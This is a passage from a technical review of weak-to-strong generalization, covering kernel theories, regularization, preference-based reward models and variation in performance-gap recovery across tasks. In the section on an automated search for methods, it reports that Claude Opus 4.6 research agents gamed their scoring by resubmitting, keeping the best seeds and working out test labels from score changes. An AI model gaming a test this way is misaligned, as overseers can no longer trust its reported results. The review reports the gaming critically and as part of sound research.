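If the student learns the truth first and the teacher's mistakes later, limiting how closely it fits the teacher should help. In the two-feature example, a student trained with a ridge penalty learns each of the teacher's weights multiplied by λ/(λ + β), where λ is the feature's learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. The best β, about 0.16, lowers the student's final error from 0.26 to 0.087, for a PGR of 0.66. Stopping training at the best moment gives a higher PGR, 0.86, but the penalty doesn't require choosing when to stop.

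Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, or from dropout, which switches off random units. LoRA didn't help at any rank they tried, and neither did averaging the weights over the course of training or training a linear classifier before finetuning the whole network. These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they are weak evidence that the methods can't work.

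These methods might also fail even if the kernel account is right. The ridge penalty in the linear approximation to finetuning holds the student near its pretrained weights, whereas weight decay normally pulls weights towards zero. Weight decay is also very weak in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a thousand steps of the usual kind of weight decay shrink the weights by only 0.1%.

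LoRA limits how many directions each layer's update can use, but it doesn't select the directions that help the model learn the true pattern. If the teacher's mistakes are as simple as the task itself, a low-rank update can fit both the task and the mistakes. Dropout adds noise to training but has no obvious bias towards the true pattern either.

One negative result fits the kernel account quite well. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students match the original labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not improve their final accuracy. Noise unrelated to the input averages out over many examples, so the systematic mistakes remain.

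Burns and colleagues suggest that regularization also failed because their students were already bad at imitating weak labels. It may matter more for a student that can fit them well. This explanation is plausible for the median student, but students at large gaps lost accuracy late in training, and stopping them at the right moment helped. Kernel theories imply that a suitable penalty should recover some of that loss. The 2023 tests did not find such a penalty, but they were not thorough enough to rule one out.

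## Why is reward modelling the weak case?

Plain finetuning recovered least on the preference data behind ChatGPT. Each example in that data is a conversation with two candidate replies and a record of which one a human rater preferred. A reward model scores each reply separately, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that reply a beats reply b:

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where x is the conversation, r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for reward models. In the weak-to-strong version the student's target is the teacher's probability for the pair, not the rater's choice.

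### The 2023 results

In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher and student were fairly close in compute. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they add that the confidence loss "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". This failure fits the idea that the loss mainly preserves a student's early answers, because early stopping helps much less in reward modelling than on language tasks.

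Adding a training step before finetuning on the weak labels helped more. This step, called generative finetuning, trains the student to predict the text of all the candidate replies, ignoring which ones raters preferred. It also improved the strong ceiling, but PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 points when measured against a ceiling given the same step. PGR also improved when the teachers got the extra step. Combining generative finetuning with early stopping on true labels raised PGR to about 30% to 40%, similar to the results of plain finetuning on language tasks and chess.

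The extra step used no preference labels and included the replies that raters ranked worst. But humans or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have picked up knowledge that a weak supervisor couldn't have provided. Repeating the experiment with replies only from weaker models would test this, but Burns and colleagues left that for later work.

### Public data and very small gaps

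Public preference data give a less consistent picture. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They used a 1B Llama model to teach an 8B one, and a 1.7B Qwen model to teach an 8B one. These are their helpfulness results for plain finetuning, with accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

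| Models | Dataset | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | 32% |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 69.47 | 72.60 | 72.64 | 99% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 74.94 | 76.68 | 77.31 | 73% |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −88% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | 173% |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −89% |

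The Llama student beat its teacher on all six datasets, and the Qwen student did so on three. The confidence loss did better than plain finetuning in six of the twelve cases and worse in the other six, which is no better than chance.

Most of these PGR values mean very little because the ceiling is barely above the teacher. For Qwen on Anthropic Helpful, the ceiling is 0.26 points above the teacher and the student gained 0.45 points, so PGR is 0.45/0.26, or 173%. The ceiling's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.72 points across runs. If the ceiling were one standard deviation higher, the same student would have a PGR of 46%, and if it were one standard deviation lower, it would fall below the teacher and PGR would be meaningless.

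A small gap probably doesn't also explain the 2023 result. Random error in a small denominator scatters PGR in both directions, as in the table, but the 2023 values stayed near 10% across many pairs of models. A small gap can lower PGR systematically too, as in the toy example with an imperfect student, but then PGR should have recovered as Burns and colleagues widened the gap, and it didn't.

The two widest gaps among the twelve cases are on HelpSteer3, where PGR was 32% and −88%. These are the most informative public results, and they are not evidence that preference data are easy.

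### An automated search for better methods

Wen and colleagues used HelpSteer data as well, in their study at Anthropic with a half-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on those the teacher was confident about;
- starting from the student's own untrained answers;
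- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

Their best PGR was 0.23. The test set included comparisons from other sources (RM-Bench and RewardBench 2), so this figure partly measures how well the student transfers to new data.

The team then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. In five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The team describes five of the methods:

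| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolutionary refinement | Finds a direction in the student's hidden states that gives opposite answers when the two replies swap places; favours examples where it agrees with the teacher; then tunes the student for confident answers that don't depend on the order | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and the student's own opinion, then corrects the labels and repeats | 0.78 |
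| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representation | 0.75 |
| Curriculum | Trains on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Weakens the labels of examples whose training loss barely falls | 0.62 |

These scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether PGR went up. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary, reports that the team caught and disqualified entries that gamed the setup, but disqualifying them doesn't remove the advantage of picking the best of many attempts. The 0.93 method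 also averages 16 trained students, so if the ceiling is a single model, part of the gain may come from averaging.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The team applied the agents' two best methods to these tasks and retuned only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human-tuned baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much weaker for code.

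The team also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the technical post it is the one that scored 0.78, so the 0.97 result has no reported test at production scale. The method only works if the base model's preferences are strong enough to correct the teacher, and they were too weak when the team asked the model to choose between reply A and reply B. The team suspects that a better way of asking, such as letting the model reason first, would have helped.

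The agents' scores are well above 0.23, even after a large allowance for selection. Low recovery on chat preferences therefore isn't a fixed property of the task, since the same two models can recover much more from the same teacher with a different training procedure.

Current theories didn't predict which procedures would work. The curriculum method, for example, changes little besides the order of the examples and the learning rate, and order doesn't appear in the theorems about fully trained students. Overlap density is closer to existing theory. It checks, among other things, whether an example's neighbours in the student's representation have the same weak label, which resembles the neighbourhood condition of Lang and colleagues. Wen and colleagues mention it as an idea that seemed alien to them, although Shin and colleagues had already published a related quantity under the same name.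 The neighbourhood theories are compatible with this method working, but they didn't identify it in advance.

### Noisy and inconsistent preferences

Noise in the preference data is an obvious possible cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that preference labels are judgments rather than ground truth, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that labels can become noisy when the two replies are too similar. Noise certainly lowers the strong ceiling, but it is much less clear that it lowers PGR.

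If a random 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of 0.2 + 0.6A. A teacher, student and ceiling with true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% would score 62%, 68% and 74%. The gap between teacher and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the student's gain shrinks from 10 points to 6, so PGR stays at 0.5.

Noise in the training labels doesn't obviously explain reward modelling's weak results either. In the theory of Dong and colleagues, the noise variance multiplies both the teacher's error and the student's, so it cancels out of their lower bound on PGR. If anything, their theory predicts good recovery on noisy data, because the student averages away many of the teacher's accidental mistakes.

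In the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, the "truth" can be the probability that a rater prefers one reply, instead of a single rater's choice. Random disagreement between raters then adds the same constant to every model's error and cancels, so it doesn't weaken the theorem's guarantee. A larger ε, the ceiling's error, does weaken the guarantee, but ε then covers only what the student's features can't represent.

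Uneven noise could still matter. If a student improves on its teacher mainly on close calls, where raters disagree most, noisy test labels would hide a larger share of the student's gain than of the ceiling's gain. Nobody seems to have measured this in a weak-to-strong experiment. HelpSteer3 would suit this test because several annotators judged its replies, so researchers could compare PGR between pairs where the annotators agreed and pairs where they didn't.

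### Learning from score differences

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only from differences between scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) explains that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every comparison between replies to the same prompt unchanged, so a reply that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. The paper argues that models trained to predict ratings on a scale get more information than models trained on comparisons.

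Existing theory can handle most of this. With a linear head on fixed features, write φ for a reply's features and v for the head's weights. The difference in scores is

v·φ(x, a) − v·φ(x, b) = v·(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)),

which is a linear model whose inputs are differences between features. The kernel of Xue and colleagues then contains inner products between those differences, and anything that depends on the prompt alone drops out. (The training loss is logistic rather than squared, as in their other classification tests.) If the features mostly describe the topic and only faintly describe the quality of a reply, little useful variation remains. But the same loss of variation affects the ceiling, so the theory allows PGR to rise or fall. None of the eight datasets on which Xue and colleagues tested their norm consists of preferences between chat replies.

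The missing information also doesn't affect the test, because adding the same number to both scores can't change which reply scores higher. The student even receives more than the teacher's preference between the two replies, since the teacher's probability reveals how far apart its scores are.

The Anthropic study provides some evidence against this explanation. Several of the agents' methods check whether the student gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. A model that scores each reply separately passes that check automatically, so these students must have read both replies together. The earlier methods still reached a PGR of only 0.23.

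A cleaner test would use the 2023 language tasks. Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no examples, one for each candidate answer. Researchers could instead pair a right answer with a wrong one and train the student on the difference between their scores. If PGR dropped to around 10%, the training format would be responsible.

### A faint concept or mistakes that are easy to copy

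Burns and colleagues tried generative finetuning because they suspected that the preference concept wasn't salient, meaning it didn't stand out in the student's representation. In the kernel theories, a salient pattern has a large eigenvalue, so the student learns it quickly. Teacher errors that the student learns easily are the opposite problem. In the same theories, these errors lie within the student's main features.

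Slow learning alone can't be the cause. If students simply needed longer to find the preference concept, more training would help, but at large gaps their accuracy started falling before the end of the first pass. What matters is how quickly the student learns the true pattern relative to the teacher's mistakes. In the two-feature example from the discussion of late training, the teacher's labels follow (0.9, 0.5), and the second weight is the mistake. The best PGR the student reaches at any point depends only on the ratio of the two learning speeds:

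| Speed of the true pattern relative to the mistake | Best PGR in squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 0.86 |
| Twice as fast | 0.43 |
| Equally fast | 0.09 |

At equal speeds, the student's weights stay proportional to its teacher's, so the student would be no more accurate than the teacher. Low salience and easily copied mistakes therefore have the same effect on PGR, and we can't tell from a low PGR which one caused it. The kernel account predicts poor recovery if the ratio is low for chat preferences, but it doesn't explain why the ratio would be low.

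Weak reward models may make predictable mistakes because they rely on reply length. Le and colleagues report that raters preferred the longer reply in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A weak teacher could get well above chance by judging length alone, and a student could then easily predict its mistakes. Nobody appears to have reported how closely the mistakes of weak reward models follow length.

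The agents' results suggest that the most learnable labels aren't the worst ones, at least on their data. Overlap density favours examples whose weak labels are easy to predict from the student's representation, and epiplexity relies on the labels the student learns most from. If the teacher's mistakes were easier to learn than its correct answers, both methods would concentrate the mistakes and PGR should fall. Instead it rose to 0.75 and 0.62. Both methods combine several ingredients, so this evidence is only suggestive.

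Low salience has more direct support, though most of the evidence for it is also indirect. Generative finetuning raised PGR without using any preference labels, and the production test at Anthropic failed because the base model's own preferences were faint. But the 2023 paper doesn't report probes on the preference data, so it doesn't show that generative finetuning made the concept easier to read from the student's features.

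Le and colleagues did run such probes, but only on students already trained on weak labels. They compared plain finetuning with their own method, which penalizes the student for moving its hidden states away from those of the pretrained model. A new linear classifier, trained on true HelpSteer3 preferences, was about four points more accurate on the penalized Llama student's features than on those of the plainly finetuned one. Plain finetuning on weak labels evidently left the preferences harder for a linear classifier to recover than the penalty did. On the datasets the students had trained on, the penalty gave higher accuracy than plain finetuning in eleven of the twelve cases and tied in the other.

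Their comparison also bears on the failure of regularization in 2023, because Le and colleagues tested the kind of penalty that kernel theories favour, one that holds the student near its pretrained state. These are the results for Llama on HelpSteer3:

| Training method | Gain over the teacher (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 1.71 | 32% |
| Lower-rank LoRA | 1.49 | 28% |
| Early stopping on validation data | 2.47 | 47% |
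| Penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 2.69 | 51% |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained hidden states | 3.57 | 67% |

The methods rank roughly as the kernel account would suggest. Stopping early or keeping the student close to its starting point helped, but limiting its capacity didn't. However, the results come from a single pair of models on one dataset, the strength of the hidden-state penalty was chosen in this same setting, and accuracies varied by up to about 0.8 points between runs.

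### A theory written for reward models

Awano and Suzuki appear to have the only weak-to-strong theory from 2025 or 2026 specifically for reward models. In it, the teacher gives the student a score for each input, and there are no comparisons between replies, so the theory can't test the score-difference explanation. It also has no term for disagreement between raters.

The theory does represent salience, using s, the dimension of the subspace to which pretraining has narrowed each task's direction. It also limits what the student can learn from a bad teacher, because the theorem can't guarantee an alignment error below the largest of three quantities: the error in the teacher's scores, the misalignment of the teacher's features, and the share of the student's inputs that belong to other tasks. All three must be at most about 1/√s, which is roughly 0.09, ignoring constants, for the s = 128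 used in the paper's simulation.

Real weak reward models probably don't meet this condition. In Le and colleagues' helpfulness tests, the teachers matched the raters' choices on only 69% to 77% of pairs, although some of that shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters. Poor recovery from such teachers would be consistent with the theory, but only because its guarantee doesn't apply to them. The theory also doesn't explain why preferences should be harder to recover than any other task with an equally inaccurate teacher.

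## Why do results differ so much between tasks?

Recovery is lowest on chat preferences, but it also varies widely among ordinary language datasets. Burns and colleagues tuned their training settings on only eight of their 22 language datasets, then used the same settings on all 22. The confidence loss closed almost the whole gap on many datasets, but it helped little or did harm on those where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

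PGR can mislead when larger models do worse than smaller ones. Suppose the teacher scores 80%, the ceiling 78% and the student 79%. The student scores one point below its teacher, yet its PGR is (79 − 80)/(78 − 80), or 0.5.

The 22 datasets include science questions (SciQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), sentence completion (HellaSwag), four parts of the ETHICS benchmark and Twitter sentiment. For confidentiality, the plots replace the dataset names with randomly ordered numbers, so outsiders can't tell which tasks had high or low recovery and which got worse with size.

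EleutherAI names the four datasets it excluded because they left no performance gap to recover: three from ETHICS, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. All three models had a ROC AUC above 0.999 on these datasets. That is strangely high for a half-billion-parameter teacher on OpenBookQA, so the prepared data may have revealed the answers. If so, part of the variation between tasks comes from how researchers prepared the datasets.

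The clearest contrast between named tasks still comes from Wen and colleagues, whose best agent-designed method recovered twice as much of the gap on checking mathematics as on checking code.

Some of the spread between tasks is probably due to sampling error. Suppose the teacher, student and ceiling score 70%, 72.5% and 75% on a test set of 1,000 examples. PGR is 0.5, but each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. If those errors were independent, PGR would have a standard error of about 0.35. Scoring all three models on the same examples reduces that standard error, but two tasks with small gaps between teacher and ceiling could still have very different PGRs by chance.

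Tasks also differ in how much similar material the student saw during pretraining. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ. A student that has seen such questions needs the weak labels mainly to learn what the task is.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A more interesting possibility is that teachers with the same accuracy make different kinds of mistakes on different tasks. Burns and colleagues tested whether that matters by constructing labels. For each dataset they started from the true answers and flipped just enough of them to match a real teacher's error rate. They chose the flipped examples in five ways:

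- at random;
- the longest prompts;
- the shortest prompts;
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident;
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was most confidently right.

They compared these with the real teacher's labels. PGR varied enormously between the six sets of labels, although all six had the same accuracy.

The training curves also differed by type of label error. Students learned the mistakes much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts than when the labels came from a real teacher. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because there was no pattern of mistakes to learn.

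A small example, not taken from any of the papers, shows how large the effect can be. The student has one feature, x, which is normally distributed around zero. The true answer is yes when x is positive, and the ceiling model is most confident when x is far from zero. The student fits a weight on x by minimizing squared error against the teacher's labels, which are +1 or −1. In each row, 30% of these labels are wrong, so the teacher's accuracy is 70%.

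| Which labels are wrong | Student's weight (1 with true labels) | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | 0.40 | 100% |
| The 30% with x nearest to zero | 0.86 | 100% |
| The 30% with x farthest from zero | −0.17 | 0% |

Examples where x is far from zero have the most influence on the fitted weight. If enough of them are labeled wrong, the student learns the rule backwards, which happens here once the wrong labels cover the most confident 24% of examples. Wrong labels on examples near zero have little effect. Labels that are 70% accurate can therefore teach the student the task perfectly or teach it the opposite, depending on which examples are wrong.

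Real students are more flexible than this one, and the longest-prompt result depends on that flexibility. A linear head with x and prompt length as separate features can't learn to reverse its answer on long prompts. If length is unrelated to x, those flips would act as random noise, which the head wouldn't learn. The finetuned networks learned the mistakes quickly, so they must have been able to combine length with the answer.

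### Mistakes the student can reproduce

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled how easily the student could copy its teacher. They took the internal features that a mid-sized GPT-4-family model computes for SciQ questions and trained linear probes on the first k of them. For example, the teacher can be a probe on 300 features and the student a probe on all of them. The student can reproduce the teacher exactly by ignoring the extra features. The teachers trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000.

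The students improved very little. Their agreement with the teacher was well above the teacher's accuracy, so they were copying its mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the data were limited and training included a light penalty on large weights.

Next, the team replaced the teachers' labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the teachers' accuracy. The same students were now much more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

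The third version combined the two by randomly flipping some of the 300-feature probe's labels. A student with all the features removed the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the probe had been before the flips.

This mixture makes PGR hard to compare between tasks. Suppose the 300-feature probe scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that copies the probe also scores 70%, so its PGR is zero. Flipping 10% of the probe's answers at random lowers the labels' accuracy to 66%. If the student still reaches 70%, its PGR rises to 4/14, or 0.29, only because the labels got worse in a way that is easy to undo. A high PGR on one task may therefore reflect many random mistakes by the teacher rather than much hidden knowledge in the student.

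In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the teacher's label in the prompt. They added text to every example in which a speaker called the answer correct or incorrect, matching the teacher's prediction, and asked what the model thought. The student could then match its teacher by reading that text.

| Training | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
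| Plain finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Plain finetuning recovered almost nothing. The confidence loss still gave real improvements on several tasks, but its average improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results are strong evidence that recovery depends on mistakes being hard to copy, and they support the team's worry that future models will easily predict human mistakes.

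### When the easy examples don't teach the hard ones

A real teacher tends to label easy examples correctly and hard ones incorrectly. To isolate the effect of this pattern, Burns and colleagues finetuned models only on easy examples with true labels.

Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how often human players of different strengths solve them. Models trained on puzzles rated at most 800 did well on the test set as a whole. Training on easy puzzles often helped on puzzles rated up to about 1500, but not on harder ones. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, the models did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

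In the language tasks, an example's difficulty was defined by the smallest model that reliably got it right. Accuracy generally rose as harder training examples were included, even though every label was true and the number of examples stayed the same. But large models often did well after training only on easy examples. They also did very well in a preliminary test in which GPT-4 judged difficulty, although its judgments were noisy, so the easy set may have included some hard examples.

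These results suggest that tasks also differ in whether learning the easy examples is enough to get the hard ones right. When it is, a teacher that fails only on hard examples does little damage. Solving the hardest chess puzzles seems to require something that easy puzzles don't teach. That might contribute to the poor results with very weak chess teachers, but it doesn't explain why PGR falls as the student grows.

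### What the theories can account for

The prediction-gap formula of Xue and colleagues, ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/n, depends on the task through the true labels y, so the same two models can have a large gap on one task and a small one on another.

The formula derives the result of the SciQ probes, at least in the simple case of exact projections. If the student's features include all of the teacher's, then projecting onto the teacher's features and then onto the student's changes nothing further, so P_sP_w = P_w. It follows that

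P_s(I − P_w)y = P_s y − P_w y.

The right-hand side is the ceiling's prediction minus the teacher's. The student is therefore exactly as far from the ceiling as its teacher, so PGR is zero. Putting the teacher's label in the prompt has the same effect, because the label becomes one of the student's features.

Random label flips, by contrast, average out because they follow no pattern that the student's main features can express. Suppose a random 30% of hard labels are wrong and the student fits the average label perfectly. It gives yes a probability of 0.7 when the true answer is yes and 0.3 when it is no. Every answer is on the right side of 0.5, so PGR in accuracy is 1. The labels' mean squared error is 0.3 and the student's is 0.09, so PGR in squared error is 0.7.

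Whether expansion, the neighbourhood condition of Lang and colleagues, holds for a task depends on how right and wrong labels are arranged among similar examples. When labels are flipped at random, the paraphrases of a mislabelled example mostly have the right label, so a student that treats them alike corrects the mistake. When the longest prompts have the wrong labels, the condition fails, because paraphrases of a very long prompt are usually long too, and most of them are also mislabelled. In the prompt experiment, a paraphrase that keeps the added sentence also keeps the teacher's mistake.

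Both accounts explain most of the artificial cases well. The experimenters designed the mistakes, so researchers can work out in advance whether the student's features express them or whether correctly labelled neighbours surround them. For natural tasks, researchers can only learn this by measuring it. Until they do, the theories are consistent with any ranking of the tasks.

### Measurements on real tasks

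The norm that Xue and colleagues tested on real data can't rank tasks properly because it doesn't use the labels. Two tasks that use the same film reviews, one about sentiment and one about whether the reviewer mentions the music, would get the same score. Their tests used the norm to rank teachers within each dataset, not to compare datasets.

Lang and colleagues came closer to an answer by measuring expansion, but they compared only two classes of film review in one dataset, and their bounds require a student that has already been trained.

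EleutherAI tried a training method that resembles a neighbourhood test. The method predicted each answer from the weak labels of the 50 nearest training examples, using activations from halfway through the untrained student's layers to measure distance. If most wrong labels were surrounded by correct ones, this vote should have corrected them. It did poorly on many datasets and occasionally beat the finetuned student on others. A logistic regression on the same activations was similarly uneven.

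Larger neighbourhoods made the vote worse on most datasets but gradually better on some. This fits the idea that helpful neighbourhoods exist only on some tasks, but distances in that layer could also reflect topic or style more than the answer. The experiment didn't test whether datasets where the vote worked had a higher PGR after ordinary finetuning, which would have been the relevant comparison.

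*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports smaller gains when the weak and strong models are more similar. This is a promising lead because researchers can measure similarity on each task before training the student on weak labels. But this correlation doesn't explain why two models are similar on one task and different on another, and no theorem covered so far predicts PGR from a similarity score for ordinary finetuning.

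Current theories explain why results can differ between tasks, and they explain several cases in which experimenters chose the mistakes. But none of the theories discussed here has been used to correctly predict which of a set of real tasks will have high recovery, based on the theory's own quantities measured before the student trains.

### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study the closely related problem of which teachers a given student should learn from and how much weight each should get. They use squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. They measure a teacher by the error that remains after the student's training has filtered it.

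For a student that projects its labels onto a set of features, the teacher's error splits into an inherited part, which the features can express, and a filtered part, which they can't. Write A for the ceiling's error. Then

student error = A + inherited error,

gain = filtered error − A.

This extends the equality between misfit and gain to a student that can't represent the truth. In the example, the teachers' average squared error is 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and A is 2. If the student filters out the 4 and inherits the 1, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than its teachers' error. If it inherits the 4 instead, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, and it does worse than its teachers.

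Mixing teachers to get the most accurate labels can leave the student with much more error than necessary. In one case from a family of examples that Li and Cai compute, two teachers have unrelated errors. The first has an error of 100.01, of which the student inherits 0.01, and the second has an error of 1.01, of which the student inherits 1. The mixture with the most accurate labels gives the first teacher 1% of the weight, and the student inherits an error of 0.98. The best mixture for the student gives the first teacher 99% of the weight, which reduces the inherited error to 0.0099.

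Li and Cai simulated groups of ten teachers and compared the teachers' accuracy with their value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the teachers' errors pointed in random directions, but only 0.34 when the student tended to inherit either most of a teacher's error or very little of it. All the experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open whether real teachers behave like this.

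The paper compares teachers for one student and one true function, so it doesn't predict differences between tasks. But one of its results limits how well anyone could predict them without true labels. For any teacher w, student s and truth y, averaging over inputs,

gain = E[w²] − E[s²] − 2E[y(w − s)].

The first two terms can be computed from the models' predictions alone, but the last requires the true labels. In one of the paper's examples, u, z and v are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v, and the student, which can't express v, predicts 2u + z. If the truth is u/2 + v, the teacher's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student does worse. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student does better. Because the inputs and both models' predictions are the same in the two cases, a method that doesn't use true labels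 has to make the same forecast for both.

The teacher in this example is worse than one trained competently on true labels would be, since always predicting zero would give an error of 1.25, lower than the teacher's in either case. Knowing how a teacher was trained also gives some information about the truth. Li and Cai show that this information narrows the possibilities, but that the sign of the gain can remain undetermined even when the teacher is perfectly trained.

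A modest number of true labels can show whether each gain is positive or negative. In one simulation, getting every sign right nine times out of ten took about 100 labels when all the gains depended on the same unknown quantity, however many gains there were. It took 749 labels when each of 256 gains depended on a separate unknown. This is encouraging for developers, but it would replace prediction with a small measurement of the outcome, and it wouldn't explain why tasks differ.

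### A test across tasks

Researchers could properly test the kernel account with existing data. They have true labels for all the public datasets, so they could compute the full formula, including y, for each dataset before training any student on weak labels. They would fix one teacher and one student, convert the predicted gaps into PGRs, publish the predicted ranking of datasets, and then run the training.

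Every task would have to use the same layer and the same values for the formula's adjustable settings, because tuning them separately, as Xue and colleagues did in their Qwen-7B experiment, would make a ranking across tasks meaningless. Each task would also need several training runs, because PGR is noisy when gaps are small.

With the 21 usable datasets in EleutherAI's replication, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The kernel formula would also have to predict the results better than simpler measures do, such as the teacher's accuracy and the size of the gap. If it only matched them, that would be evidence that easy tasks differ from hard ones, but not that the overlap between mistakes and features is the reason.
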